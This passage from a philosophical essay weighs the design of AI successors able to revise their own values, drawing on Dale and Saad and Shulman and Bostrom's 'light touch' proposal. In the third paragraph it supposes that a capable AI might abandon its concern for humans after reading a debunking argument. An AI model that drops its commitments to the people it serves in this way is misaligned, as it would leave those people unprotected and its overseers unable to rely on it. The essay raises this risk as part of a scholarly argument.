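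Designing beings that can revise their values would therefore help. If the heirs could have come to reject their civilization and didn't, we would be closer to the last row of the table, and their approval would be some evidence in its favor. A designer who is unsure which theory of well-being is true has another reason to do this, because her heirs might discover that she was wrong. Dale and Saad mention that AI systems with moral status may be owed some say over their own values. They add that even if the systems have no such status, giving them some control might encourage them to cooperate with us.

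None of these reasons requires an objective theory. A subjectivist can also think fixed wants are dangerous, because circumstances change. If the settlers' island became too cold for small wooden rooms, people who could learn to like something else would do better than people who couldn't. Conitzer's first humans, who never became curious about disease, lost most of their ants.

Beings that can reconsider their lives may come to regret them, though, and an antifrustrationist would count every regret against the designer. They may also quarrel. They would probably need more resources, so a civilization of revisable minds might lose ground to less demanding copies with fixed values unless it restricted the copying. Revision also might not lead to better values. Dale and Saad warn that a capable AI system might change its values drastically after reading a debunking argument, whether or not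 the argument was sound. If such an argument convinced heirs that their concern for humans was an accident of how we trained them, they might drop it.

A designer who gave the heirs the ability to revise their values would also have to decide what they found persuasive, how easily they got bored and whether they enjoyed disagreement. If she chose these traits carefully enough, she could make minds that reconsidered their values every year and always reached the conclusion she wanted. One test is whether she can predict the result. Their approval is worth something if she would be surprised to learn that it had survived a century of argument.

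Shulman and Bostrom's "light touch" suggests a compromise in which the designer fixes only the heirs' concern for existing humans and leaves them free to revise everything else. We could then learn something from the heirs' opinions of their art, friendships and government. Their agreement that humans should keep a share of the world would still not be evidence of whether the share was fair. Humans would have to defend it with arguments that didn't rely on the heirs' consent.
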